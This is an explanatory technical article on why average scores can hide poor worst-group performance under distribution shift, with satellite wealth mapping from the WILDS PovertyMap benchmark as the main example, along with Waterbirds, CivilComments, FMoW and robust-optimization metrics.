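# Worst-Group and Average Performance under Distribution Shift, with Satellite Poverty Mapping as the Main Example

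## Distribution shift, groups and satellite poverty maps

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict the wealth of African villages from satellite images and tested it on places in countries absent from the training data. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.78 over all the test places. When urban and rural places were scored separately, the lower of the two correlations was 0.45.

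WILDS is a benchmark, a public collection of ten datasets with fixed training data, test data and scoring rules for comparing methods. One of the datasets, PovertyMap, pairs satellite images of villages and urban neighbourhoods with a wealth score from household surveys. The figures of 0.78 and 0.45 come from the same predictions. The first is the overall correlation, computed over all test places together. The second is the worst-group score, which is the lowest score among a stated list of groups, here the urban and the rural places. A reader who saw only the overall figure would overrate the model's ability to tell a poor village from a slightly less poor one.

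### Shift as a change in the mix of groups

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it. Koh and colleagues describe such shifts with a mixture model. The data come from a number of groups, which are named parts such as hospitals, regions or rural places (Koh and colleagues write "domains", and other papers "subpopulations"). Each group *g* has its own distribution $P_g$: the inputs that occur in it, together with the right answers, in the frequencies with which they occur there. Training and test data are both mixes of these groups, in which group *g* has the share $q_g$:

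$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g$$

The shares in each mix add up to 1. The distributions $P_g$ are the same in both formulas, so only the shares differ between training and test. For example, if rural places make up 60% of the training data and 90% of the test data, the relationship between images and wealth in rural places is still the same in both.

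In a subpopulation shift, every test group also occurs in the training data and only the shares differ. The CivilComments dataset in WILDS is an example. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups are comments that mention a particular identity, such as Muslim, female or Black. Some of these groups are small minorities in the training data, and a model can learn to treat the mere mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. (A comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap and depart a little from the formula.)

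In domain generalization, no test group appears in the training data, so $q_g^{\text{train}}$ is zero for every test group. In the Camelyon17 dataset, for example, a model learns to find tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue from some hospitals and is tested on images from a different hospital, where staff may stain the tissue differently. The task is feasible only because hospitals are similar in most respects.

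Koh and colleagues typically aim to minimize error on the worst test group under subpopulation shift, and to get a low average error over the test data under domain generalization.

Many real problems have features of both kinds of shift. A group may be present in the training data but so rare that it is almost new to the model. Some datasets also combine the two shifts by design. In FMoW, the task is to identify the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, but both sets cover the same world regions.

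PovertyMap is also such a hybrid. It has 46 groups, one urban and one rural for each of 23 countries. No country appears in both the training and the test data, so it tests domain generalization across countries, but both sets include urban and rural places. The mixture model fits the coarser urban-rural division only loosely, because it assumes that each group keeps the same distribution, and one country's villages may look different from another's. Koh and colleagues give roofs as an example. In Kenya and Uganda, a thatched roof tends to indicate a poor household and a metal roof a wealthier one, while in another country a metal roof might be a sign of poverty. A model that had learned the Kenyan pattern would then make errors in that country that a change in the proportions of urban and rural places could not explain.

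### Accuracy and correlation

Models that predict a label, such as toxic or not toxic, are usually scored by accuracy, the share of examples they label correctly. Every example counts equally, so each group's weight in the score is its share of the test set.

Wealth is a number, and for numbers the poverty-mapping literature mostly uses the Pearson correlation, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line:

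$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \cdot \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the prediction for place *i* minus the mean prediction, and $b_i$ is the true value for that place minus the mean true value. For example, a model might predict wealth of 1, 3, 2 and 4 for four villages whose true wealth is 1, 2, 3 and 4, getting the poorest and richest right but swapping the middle two. Both means are 2.5. The products of the deviations add up to 4 and each sum of squares is 5, so *r* is 4/5, or 0.8.

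A constant error or a wrong scale leaves *r* unchanged. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ. If the model above had doubled each of its predictions and added 10, it would have predicted 12, 16, 14 and 18, far too high for every village, and *r* would still be 0.8. This does little harm to an agency that wants to find the poorest hundred villages, since it needs only their order. But an agency that wants to know how many villages lie below a fixed line also needs the predicted values to be accurate, which *r* does not measure.

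R-squared, the square of *r*, is the share of the variation in true values that a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for. It is a smaller number than *r* for the same result. An *r* of 0.78 corresponds to an r-squared of about 0.61, and an *r* of 0.45 to about 0.20. Some papers on poverty maps report *r* and others r-squared, so readers need to convert the figures to the same measure before comparing them.

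Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) replaces each value with its position in the order and then computes *r* on the positions. It measures how well the predicted order matches the true order, whether or not the relation is a straight line. Predictions of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the four villages would have a rank correlation of 1 but an *r* of only 0.82.

### From household survey to wealth map

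*Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines poverty mapping as using inference to connect an established measure of poverty to geographical units. A satellite image shows roofs, roads, fields and lights but doesn't show wealth directly, so a model has to learn from surveyed places how these features relate to what people own.

The data behind PovertyMap come from *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020). They cover 19,669 survey clusters in 23 African countries. A cluster is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Survey teams visited them between 2009 and 2016 in 43 rounds of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a long-running programme of nationally representative household surveys. The teams interviewed about 26 households per cluster on average, more than 500,000 in all.

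The surveys record possessions and housing, but not income or spending. They cover the number of rooms, electricity, the quality of the floor, water supply and toilet, and whether the household has a phone, radio, television, car or motorbike. Yeh and colleagues turned the answers into an asset wealth index by taking their first principal component, which is the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between households. The index has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across households. The wealth of a place is the average index of its surveyed households. One rural place in Angola has a value of −1.106, and one urban place there has a value of 2.347.

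Yeh and colleagues computed the weights once, for all countries and years together, so that a given value would mean the same in every country and year. This assumes that a radio or a good floor is as good a sign of wealth in one country as in another. To check, they built the index in other ways, including separately for each country, and the r-squared between these versions and the original was between 0.80 and 0.98. The index is still a relative measure of possessions and has no poverty line. In the few surveys that allowed a comparison with household consumption, the more usual basis for poverty statistics, the r-squared between village wealth and the logarithm of consumption was 0.50.

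For each place, Yeh and colleagues then collected two kinds of satellite image, each covering a square 6.72 km on a side. The daytime images come from the Landsat satellites, whose pixels are 30 m wide and whose seven bands include infrared and heat as well as visible colours. Because clouds spoil many single pictures, each daytime image is a composite in which every pixel is the median of its cloud-free values over three years. The night-time images record artificial light, in pixels somewhat under 1 km wide. Night lights are an old proxy for economic activity, but Tan and colleagues point out that they are less useful for finding the poorest areas, where there is little or no light. Bright light can also mislead, since some of the brightest pixels in southern Nigeria are gas flares at oil fields.

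The model uses two convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, one for daytime images and one for nighttime images. Each learns on its own which image features are associated with wealth. Training adjusts each network to minimize the average squared difference between predicted and surveyed wealth across the training places. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a model, and it gives each surveyed place the same weight, whatever its group. A linear formula then combines the features from both networks to predict the wealth index.

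To simulate using the model in a country without surveys, Yeh and colleagues divided the 23 countries into five sets with about the same number of places. They trained the networks on three sets, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth, then rotated the sets. The predictions explained about 70% of the variation in surveyed wealth within countries the model had not been trained on (an *r* of about 0.84).

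Once trained, the model needs only satellite images to predict wealth. Yeh and colleagues divided Nigeria into tiles about 7.65 km wide and predicted the wealth of each for 2012 to 2014, processing about 9.1 billion pixels. The whole run took less than 30 hours, including four hours of training. A national household survey takes months or years, and the researchers estimate that it costs 1 to 2 million dollars on average.

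### Places without surveys

Interest in such maps stems partly from cost and partly from how infrequent surveys are. In most African countries, at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of consumption or assets. Yeh and colleagues calculated that at the current pace a given African household would take part in such a survey less than once in 1,000 years, while satellites take a cloud-free image of its location about once a week.

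A survey can represent a country well and still miss most of its localities. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) found that the 2018 DHS interviewed people in 13.8% of Nigeria's wards, the country's smallest administrative units. The share of comparable units covered was 16.1% in Indonesia and 32.0% in Peru. An official who wants to send money to Nigeria's poorest wards therefore has no survey figure for about six in seven of the country's wards.

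The supply of new surveys has since become less certain. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that early in 2025 the US government terminated a $236.8 million contract that was to support the DHS until 2029, and more than two dozen active surveys stopped abruptly. Later funding, including a three-year grant from the Gates Foundation, has kept part of the programme going. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, 15 surveys were under way in 2026, in a narrower programme than before. With fewer surveys, a satellite prediction will be the only local figure for more places, but models will also have fewer places with recent survey data to learn from. Yeh and colleagues recommend using their method to amplify surveys, not to replace them.

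Governments have already used such maps to distribute money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo had no register of poor households for its cash programme, Novissi, and its last census, from 2011, held no information on wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) estimated the wealth of each canton, the country's smallest administrative unit, for the programme's extension to rural areas. They did this by taking the population-weighted average of satellite wealth estimates for cells of 2.4 by 2.4 km. The extension went to the 100 poorest cantons, where another model, trained on mobile phone records, identified the poorest subscribers.

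In January 2021, the Nigerian government chose satellite-based poverty maps to guide an expansion of cash transfers to the urban poor. Such a programme has to rank urban places against one another, so the correlation among urban places is more informative than the correlation across urban and rural places combined.

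## What an average score can hide

Accuracy is the easiest score for working out how far one group can fall below the overall score, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 villages into poor and not poor. Of these, 900 lie in the lowlands and 100 in the highlands. The model gets 864 of the lowland villages right (96%) and 60 of the highland villages (60%). In total it is right about 924 villages, or 92.4%, which is 0.9 × 96% plus 0.1 × 60%. In general, if group *g* makes up a share $q_g$ of the test set and the model's accuracy in that group is $A_g$, the average accuracy is

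$$A = \sum_g q_g A_g$$

The formula requires every example to belong to exactly one group. It also holds for any other score that is a mean over examples, such as the average squared error. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) write the average loss, the error measure that standard training minimizes, as the same kind of sum. They group patients by the combination of medical tests each has had, and point out that a model with a low average loss can still do poorly in some groups, particularly those with few patients in the training data.

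### How low one group can score

The formula also gives the lowest score that an average leaves open. Take one group with share *q* and accuracy $A_g$, and let *B* be the accuracy over all the other examples. Then

$$A = qA_g + (1-q)B \qquad\text{so}\qquad A_g = \frac{A - (1-q)B}{q}$$

For a given average, $A_g$ is lowest when *B* is as high as possible. Accuracy cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0, so

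$$A_g \ge \max\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-q)}{q}\right)$$

If a model averages 95% accuracy and a group makes up 10% of the test set, the model's accuracy on that group could be as low as (0.95 − 0.90)/0.10, or 50%. In a test set of 1,000 examples, the model makes 50 errors, and all of them could fall among the group's 100 examples. If the group had only 50 examples, a 5% share, the model could be wrong about every one. Accuracy on a group can be zero whenever the group's share of the test set is no larger than the overall error rate.

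| Group's share of the test set | Lowest possible score at a 90% average | At a 95% average | At a 99% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are limits, and a group reaches its limit only if the model is perfect on the rest of the data. If the model with the 95% average scored 97% on the other nine tenths of the data, it would score 77% on the 10% group. Many groups can't be at their limits at once, because the 50 errors are divided among them. With twenty groups of equal size, the model could score zero on one only if it made no errors on the other nineteen.

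Squared error has no upper limit, so a group's score can be much further from the average. For a given overall error, a group's average squared error is highest when every other example has zero error. It then equals the overall error divided by the group's share of the examples, so a group with a 10% share can have ten times the overall error.

A small group is often the overlap of two larger ones. Suppose 20% of the people in a sample are over 65, 25% live in rural areas, and 5% are both. A model with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every rural person over 65 and right about everyone else. Its accuracy would still be 75% among the over-65s and 80% among rural people, so neither figure would show that it is always wrong about people in both groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that researchers cross the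 two or three attributes that matter most for the decision and report a score for each combination, if the samples are large enough.

The Waterbirds image dataset is designed so that a model can have high average accuracy while failing completely on some groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model that used only the background would score 95% on this mix, but 0% on waterbirds against land and 0% on landbirds against water.

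The models that Sagawa and colleagues trained did use the bird to some extent. With standard training, the average test accuracy was 97.3% and the accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 60.0%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was still 93.8%, but the accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. If each group is weighted by its share of the training images, going from no correct answers in that group to all correct would raise the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

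The averages also depend on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, half the waterbirds appear on land and half on water, and the same is true of the landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues split the images this way to have enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They then calculated the average by weighting each of the four groups' accuracies by that group's share of the training data. The same predictions would have produced a different average if they had counted every test image equally.

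### When the average ranks two models wrongly

An average can also lead a user to pick the worse of two models, if the mix of groups where the model will be used differs from the mix in the test set. Model 1 is the one from the village example, with 96% accuracy in the majority group and 60% in the minority. Model 2 scores 92% in the majority and 84% in the minority. If the minority's share is *q*, their averages in percent are

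$$A_1 = 96 - 36q \qquad\qquad A_2 = 92 - 8q$$

The two averages are equal when 28*q* = 4, or *q* = 1/7 (about 14%). Model 1 has the higher average below that share, and model 2 does above it.

| Minority's share | Average of model 1 | Average of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| One seventh | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 84.0% |

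On a test set with a 10% minority, model 1 scores 1.2 points higher on average than model 2. If an agency therefore chose model 1 and used it where the minority makes up 30%, it would score 4.4 points lower than model 2, even though the models and groups are the same and only the minority's share has changed.

Such changes in the mix are common. Konti and colleagues note that the shares of their patient groups reflect how often doctors ordered each combination of tests when the data were collected, and that these shares may change as clinical practice does. Deciding where to use a model can change the mix much more abruptly. When Togo extended its cash programme to rural areas, the rural share of the places that mattered rose to 100%.

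A user who knows each group's share of the new mix can put those shares into the formula and calculate each model's average there. The only other numbers needed are the model's scores on each group. These can't be recovered from the average, because many different sets of group scores give the same average, and this is a good reason to publish both.

Sagawa and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on Waterbirds. They compared standard training (ERM) with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. After they tuned both methods, ERM had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, while Group DRO had 93.5% and 91.4%. ERM is therefore ahead by 3.5 points on the training mix. But Group DRO scores at least 91.4% in every group, so it would lead by at least 27.7 points on images from ERM's worst group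 alone.

By the same figures, even if ERM classified every image in the other three groups correctly, its average would fall below 91.4% once its worst group made up more than about 24% of the images. Group DRO would therefore have the higher average in an equal mix of the four groups, where each makes up 25%.

### The lowest average over all mixes

Often nobody knows the future mix. The worst-group score then has a precise meaning: it is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the same groups can produce. To prove this, let *m* be the lowest of the group accuracies. Since every $A_g$ is at least *m* and the shares add up to 1, every mix satisfies

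$$\sum_g q_g A_g \ \ge\ \sum_g q_g\, m \ =\ m$$

A mix that consists entirely of the lowest-scoring group has an average of exactly *m*, so no higher guarantee is possible.

For a measure of error, where high values are bad, the highest group error is, by the same argument, the highest average error over all mixes. Sagawa and colleagues use this form of the result to justify Group DRO, because reducing the worst group's loss also reduces the highest average loss that any change in the shares could cause.

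In the two-model example, whatever the mix, the average can't fall below 60% for model 1 or 84% for model 2. These minimums allow for extreme mixes that may never occur. If an agency knew that the minority would never exceed 30%, it could raise model 1's minimum to 85.2%, and 60% would be needlessly pessimistic. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) allows for such knowledge by limiting how far the shares may move from those in the training data. Its experiments leave out this limit because researchers who study this kind of problem usually assume they have no reliable information about future shares.

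### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that every future example belongs to one of the listed groups, and that only the groups' shares change, not the model's accuracy within each group. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) states a condition that would guarantee the second assumption for image data: images of a particular kind of bird on a particular background have the same distribution in training and test.

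A worst-group guarantee assumes that every group is listed, and a new country breaks that assumption. Suppose a model scored at least 80% in every country where researchers tested it. An agency then uses it on new data, a fifth of which comes from a country without surveys. Accuracy in that country could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum for the combined data is 0.8 × 80%, or 64%. If all the data came from the new country, there would be no guarantee. For example, a model that relied on metal roofs as a sign of wealth could score well in every listed country and fail in the new one.

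Any guarantee for a new group requires an assumption about how it resembles the old ones. Mahajan and colleagues study a version of Waterbirds in which waterbirds on land appear only in the test data. This case is favourable because the model has seen waterbirds on water and other birds on land during training. The paper proves that a classifier can generalise to the missing combination if bird and background contribute to the image in a particular additive way. Accuracy on the three groups seen in training does not show whether this condition holds.

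Groups can also be missing from the list because nobody thought to define them. Each listed group is a mix of smaller ones, so its average score can hide poor performance on some of them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines this problem in a model that detects an enlarged heart. Among groups defined by recorded patient information, Black patients had the largest disparity, with accuracy 3 percentage points below the average. Among 17 subgroups the researchers discovered in the data, the largest accuracy gap was 26 points. Some spread is expected across so many subgroups, but the differences in accuracy were statistically significant in 8 of the 17. A hospital whose patients mostly resembled the worst of these subgroups could get much lower accuracy than the scores for the listed groups suggest.

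The other assumption fails when the content of a group changes, as it does in FMoW, the land-use dataset, whose groups are five world regions. Koh and colleagues trained a model on images from 2002 to 2013. On other images from the same years, its accuracy in the lowest-scoring region was 58.3%. If only the mix of regions had changed after that, the average could not have fallen below 58.3%. The average on images from 2016 to 2018 was 53.0%, so accuracy must have fallen within at least one region.

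All five regions lost accuracy on the later images, and Africa lost by far the most, falling from 69.1% to 32.3%. Africa had been one of the two best regions on the earlier images, so a user who tracked only the region that scored lowest on those images would have missed its decline. The later images do not seem to be hard enough in themselves to explain the whole drop. When Koh and colleagues took half of the training images from 2013 to 2018, without increasing the total number, accuracy on the later images in the lowest-scoring region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. They suggest that Africa may have changed more drastically over the period than other regions.

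A group's content can appear to change even when no time has passed, because a small sample may represent the group badly. Jo and colleagues found that dividing a minority group's examples differently between training and test data could make leading methods for protecting the worst group fail. Their own method therefore accounts for changes within groups as well as changes in each group's share of the data. It lets each group's data move a limited distance from the training data, and the limit is wider for smaller groups, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. The worst case the method allows for can be worse than any group score in the original data.

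Even when both assumptions hold, the results above apply only to scores that are means over examples, such as accuracy and squared error. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual guarantee over all mixes no longer holds when the score is a ratio of averages. Correlation is also a ratio, and the means subtracted in computing it change with the mix. If PovertyMap's 0.78 overall and 0.45 in the worse group were accuracies, the other group would have to score above 0.78. This doesn't follow for correlations, because the overall correlation is not generally a weighted sum of the group correlations.

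## How a worst-group score is defined

If a model has the score $A_g$ in group *g*, its worst-group score over a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$ is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} A_g$$

$A_g$ can be any score that makes sense within a single group, such as accuracy in FMoW or correlation in PovertyMap. If $A_g$ measures error, the worst-group score is the maximum over groups instead of the minimum. Other benchmarks use different within-group scores, or replace the minimum with a less extreme summary of the low scores. These choices can change which of two models ranks higher.

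### Five scores for one model

Suppose a model sorts villages into poor and not poor in five regions.

| Region | Share of villages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% |
| B | 25% | 85% |
| C | 15% | 80% |
| D | 7% | 70% |
| E | 3% | 55% |

The same predictions yield at least five different scores:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over all villages | 84.8% |
| Equal-weight mean of the regions | 76.0% |
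| Mean over the worst-served tenth of villages | 65.5% |
| 10th percentile of the regions | 55% or 61% |
| Minimum | 55.0% |

The equal-weight mean is the sum of the five accuracies divided by five, so a village in region E counts nearly 17 times as much as one in region A. Koh and colleagues use this kind of mean for GlobalWheat, a dataset of wheat photographs in which some photography sessions produced far more images than others. The weakness of an equal-weight mean is that it depends on where the borders lie. If a government divided region A into five smaller regions, each with 90% accuracy, the mean would rise from 76% to 82.2% and the minimum would stay at 55%, even though the predictions were the same.

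A low percentile suits data with very many groups. In the Amazon dataset in WILDS, a model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews, and each reviewer is a group. Among thousands of reviewers, the lowest accuracy may belong to someone who wrote a few odd reviews, so Koh and colleagues score models by the 10th percentile of the reviewers' accuracies. About nine in ten reviewers get at least that accuracy. The percentile would not change even if accuracy for the remaining tenth fell to zero. A percentile is barely meaningful for five regions. The 10th percentile is 55% if the convention is to pick an actual region's accuracy, and 61% if it is to interpolate between the two lowest.

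The mean over the worst-served tenth covers the regions with the lowest accuracy, added in order until they contain 10% of the villages. Regions E and D together contain exactly 10%, so the mean is (3 × 55 + 7 × 70)/10, or 65.5%. The worst-served fifth also includes two thirds of region C, which raises the mean to 72.75%. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and a share of 3% or less gives the minimum.

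A change to the model can raise the minimum but lower the tail mean. Suppose a new version gains 5 points in region E and loses 10 in region D, leaving both at 60%. The minimum rises by 5 points, but the mean over the worst-served tenth falls from 65.5% to 60%, and the average and the equal-weight mean also fall. D has more than twice as many villages as E, and its accuracy falls by twice as much as E's rises, but the minimum depends only on whichever region is lowest.

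### Classes and error rates

The groups can also be the labels themselves, and the minimum is then called worst-class accuracy. For the village model, this is the accuracy among poor villages or the accuracy among the rest, whichever is lower. Anyone with labelled test data can calculate it without information about regions or demographics.

For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues take the comments that mention each of eight identities and calculate the true positive rate (the share of toxic comments that the model flags) and the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments that it does not flag). The worst-group score is the lowest of these sixteen rates.

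A group's accuracy can hide low accuracy on part of the group, just as an overall average can hide low accuracy on a whole group. Suppose a fifth of the villages in region A are poor, and the model misclassifies half of them but no other villages there. Its accuracy in region A is still 90%. Suppose also that in region E it classifies 55% of the poor villages and 55% of the others correctly. Region A has the higher accuracy overall, but the lowest accuracy in either region is the 50% for region A's poor villages. This is the more serious failure for a programme that gives money to poor villages.

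Neither kind of rate measures precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. For example, if 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a model that flags 30 of them and 20 harmless ones has a true positive rate of 60% and a precision of 60%. A second model that flags 45 toxic comments and 105 harmless ones raises the lower of the true positive and true negative rates from 60% to about 89%, but its precision is only 30%.

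### Worst-case subpopulations without named groups

The worst-served tenth in the example consists of whole regions from a list. Researchers have extended the idea to latent subpopulations, which are groups present in the data but not labeled. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) presents a training method for data with such groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses a similar idea to score a trained model.

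In their definition, the user chooses a set of attributes *Z*, such as region, age or the year of an image, and the smallest share α that a subpopulation may have. A subpopulation is then any distribution $Q_Z$ that could make up at least that share of the whole population's distribution $P_Z$:

$$P_Z = a\,Q_Z + (1-a)\,Q'_Z \quad\text{with } a \ge \alpha$$

Here $Q'_Z$ is the rest of the population. Let μ(*Z*) be the model's expected loss on examples with attributes *Z*. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest mean loss that any permitted subpopulation can have:

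$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q_Z} \ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q_Z}\left[\mu(Z)\right]$$

A subpopulation may contain more of some attribute values and fewer of others, but it can't overrepresent the mistakes among examples with the same attributes, because each of those examples counts as the mean loss μ(*Z*). Its mean loss is therefore highest when the share α consists of the attribute values with the highest μ(*Z*). If *Z* is the region and α is 10%, $W_\alpha$ in the village example is an error of 34.5%, which corresponds to the 65.5% accuracy above. In finance, this mean loss in the worst α of outcomes is a standard measure of risk called conditional value at risk.

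There are infinitely many subpopulations to search, but a known result reduces the problem to finding one number, η:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\ 0)\right] \right\}$$

If η is an error of 30% in the example, only region E exceeds it, by 15 points. E has 3% of the villages, so the expected excess is 0.45 points. Dividing that by 0.1 gives 4.5 points, and adding the 30 gives 34.5% again. An η of 10% would give 62%, which is why the formula takes the minimum over η.

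The definition is most useful for continuous attributes, such as age or location, which have no natural list of groups. It also covers combinations of attributes without anyone having to list them. However, μ(*Z*) cannot be observed directly, so Li and colleagues estimate it with a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the attributes. This adds estimation error.

Choosing α takes judgement. Li and colleagues give the example of predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To ensure good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race, they suggest setting α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5%. The guarantee then holds for every subpopulation of at least that size, whether or not it is defined by race or age. When they defined subpopulations by all the recorded patient features, the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the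 average loss.

A user can also start with a required accuracy and find the smallest worst-served share of villages that meets it. If the village model must be right at least 70% of the time, its mean accuracy over the worst-served villages reaches that level when they make up 14.5% of the total. Every subpopulation defined by region that includes at least 14.5% of the villages therefore meets the requirement. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better.

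One test used FMoW, a land-use dataset, to see whether the score would help someone choose a model for future data. Four models had accuracies of 59% to 61% on images from the same years as the training data. The one with the lowest average loss was a network trained with a penalty meant to make it rely on patterns that hold in every group. But a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images with captions, had a much lower loss in the worst-case subpopulations defined by the images' metadata. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had an accuracy of 56% overall and 38% in Africa, against 51% and 31% for the model with the lowest average loss. With only four models and one shift, the comparison shows that choosing by the score can work better than choosing by the average, but not how often it does.

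### Why the errors must not define the group

The attributes *Z* limit what a subpopulation can be. Without that limit, any set of examples would qualify, including a set that consists entirely of the model's mistakes. For a model with an overall error rate *e*, the accuracy on the worst share α would then equal the lowest score that an average leaves open for a group of that size:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

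A model with 10% errors would therefore always score zero on its worst tenth. The village model, with 15.2% errors, would also score zero, even if its accuracy were 84.8% in every region. The formula depends only on the model's average error, so it gives no information about who is badly served.

The formula also ranks models in the same order as the average, except when they tie at zero. Models with 8% and 10% errors would score 60% and 50% on their worst fifth, but both would score zero on their worst twentieth. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar result for a broad family of methods that let an imagined adversary change the weight of each example within a limit. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%, the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, so choosing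 by worst-case error gives the same model as choosing by average error but takes much more calculation.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) describes the problem as confusing observed loss with expected loss. Two villages can look identical in a satellite image although one is richer, perhaps because many of its people receive money from relatives abroad. A model given only the image must make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. A "group" of the villages it got wrong has a high observed loss, but nobody could have identified those villages from the image, and new villages with the same image would not all have the same error. If subpopulations can depend only on the inputs, the score uses the same expected loss for both villages.

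Defining groups by inputs alone isn't quite enough, though, because nearly every satellite image is unique. If the image fully determines the right answer, a model scored by accuracy has an expected loss of either zero or one on each image, so selecting the worst images is the same as selecting the model's errors. Duchi and colleagues deal with this by assuming that expected loss changes smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar losses. They also suggest defining groups only by the attributes that matter, such as location. Under either approach, examples count as a badly served group only if the model does badly on many that are similar or share those attributes.

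Their input-based definition assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same across subpopulations. They give predicting reoffending as a case where this is probably false. The same type of crime may predict reoffending differently across racial groups because of unmeasured factors such as income and location. Metal roofs pose the same kind of problem in poverty mapping, because they indicate wealth in Kenya but may not elsewhere.

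### Choosing the groups

When the groups have names, someone has to choose the list of groups, and two worst-group scores are comparable only if they use the same list. For any score that is a mean over examples, a group's score is a weighted average of the scores of its parts, so at least one part scores no higher than the whole. Splitting groups therefore never raises the worst-group score, and merging them never lowers it. If the agency in the example treated regions D and E as a single region, its worst-group accuracy would be 65.5% instead of 55%.

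Groups can be defined by combining the label with another attribute. In Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups the same way for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair and the attribute is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. People who wrote contradictions for the dataset often used words such as "never", so the groups combine the three labels with the presence or absence of such words.

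Crossing the label with the shortcut attribute matters because a model that uses a shortcut makes its errors where the shortcut and the label disagree. In the Waterbirds training mix, a classifier that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%, although it would misclassify every image in two of the four groups. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well for choosing among trained models when there were no group labels. How well it works must depend on how often the shortcut and the label disagree in the data used to choose the model. If each class were split evenly between the two backgrounds, the same classifier would score 50% in each class.

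Defining groups by the label as well as the attribute also makes the guarantee stricter, because it must then hold even for a future mix made up entirely of blond men, or entirely of poor villages. An agency would usually expect both labels to occur. When Li and colleagues added the land-use label to the attributes that define subpopulations in FMoW, the worst-case performance of all four models dropped markedly.

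**Coarse groups.** PovertyMap's score groups places only as urban or rural, a division Koh and colleagues chose because earlier work had found wealth especially hard to predict within each category. Because the groups are not also split by country, the score cannot show that a model does badly in one country's villages. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in FMoW. Performance looked much the same across regions and across years when they examined each separately, but it varied substantially between combinations of the two.

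The CivilComments groups overlap, so a comment that mentions both Black and LGBTQ people counts in two of them. The minimum group score is still a lower bound on performance for any mix of the listed groups. But it doesn't cover comments that mention none of the eight identities, and it can miss poor performance on comments that belong to more than one group.

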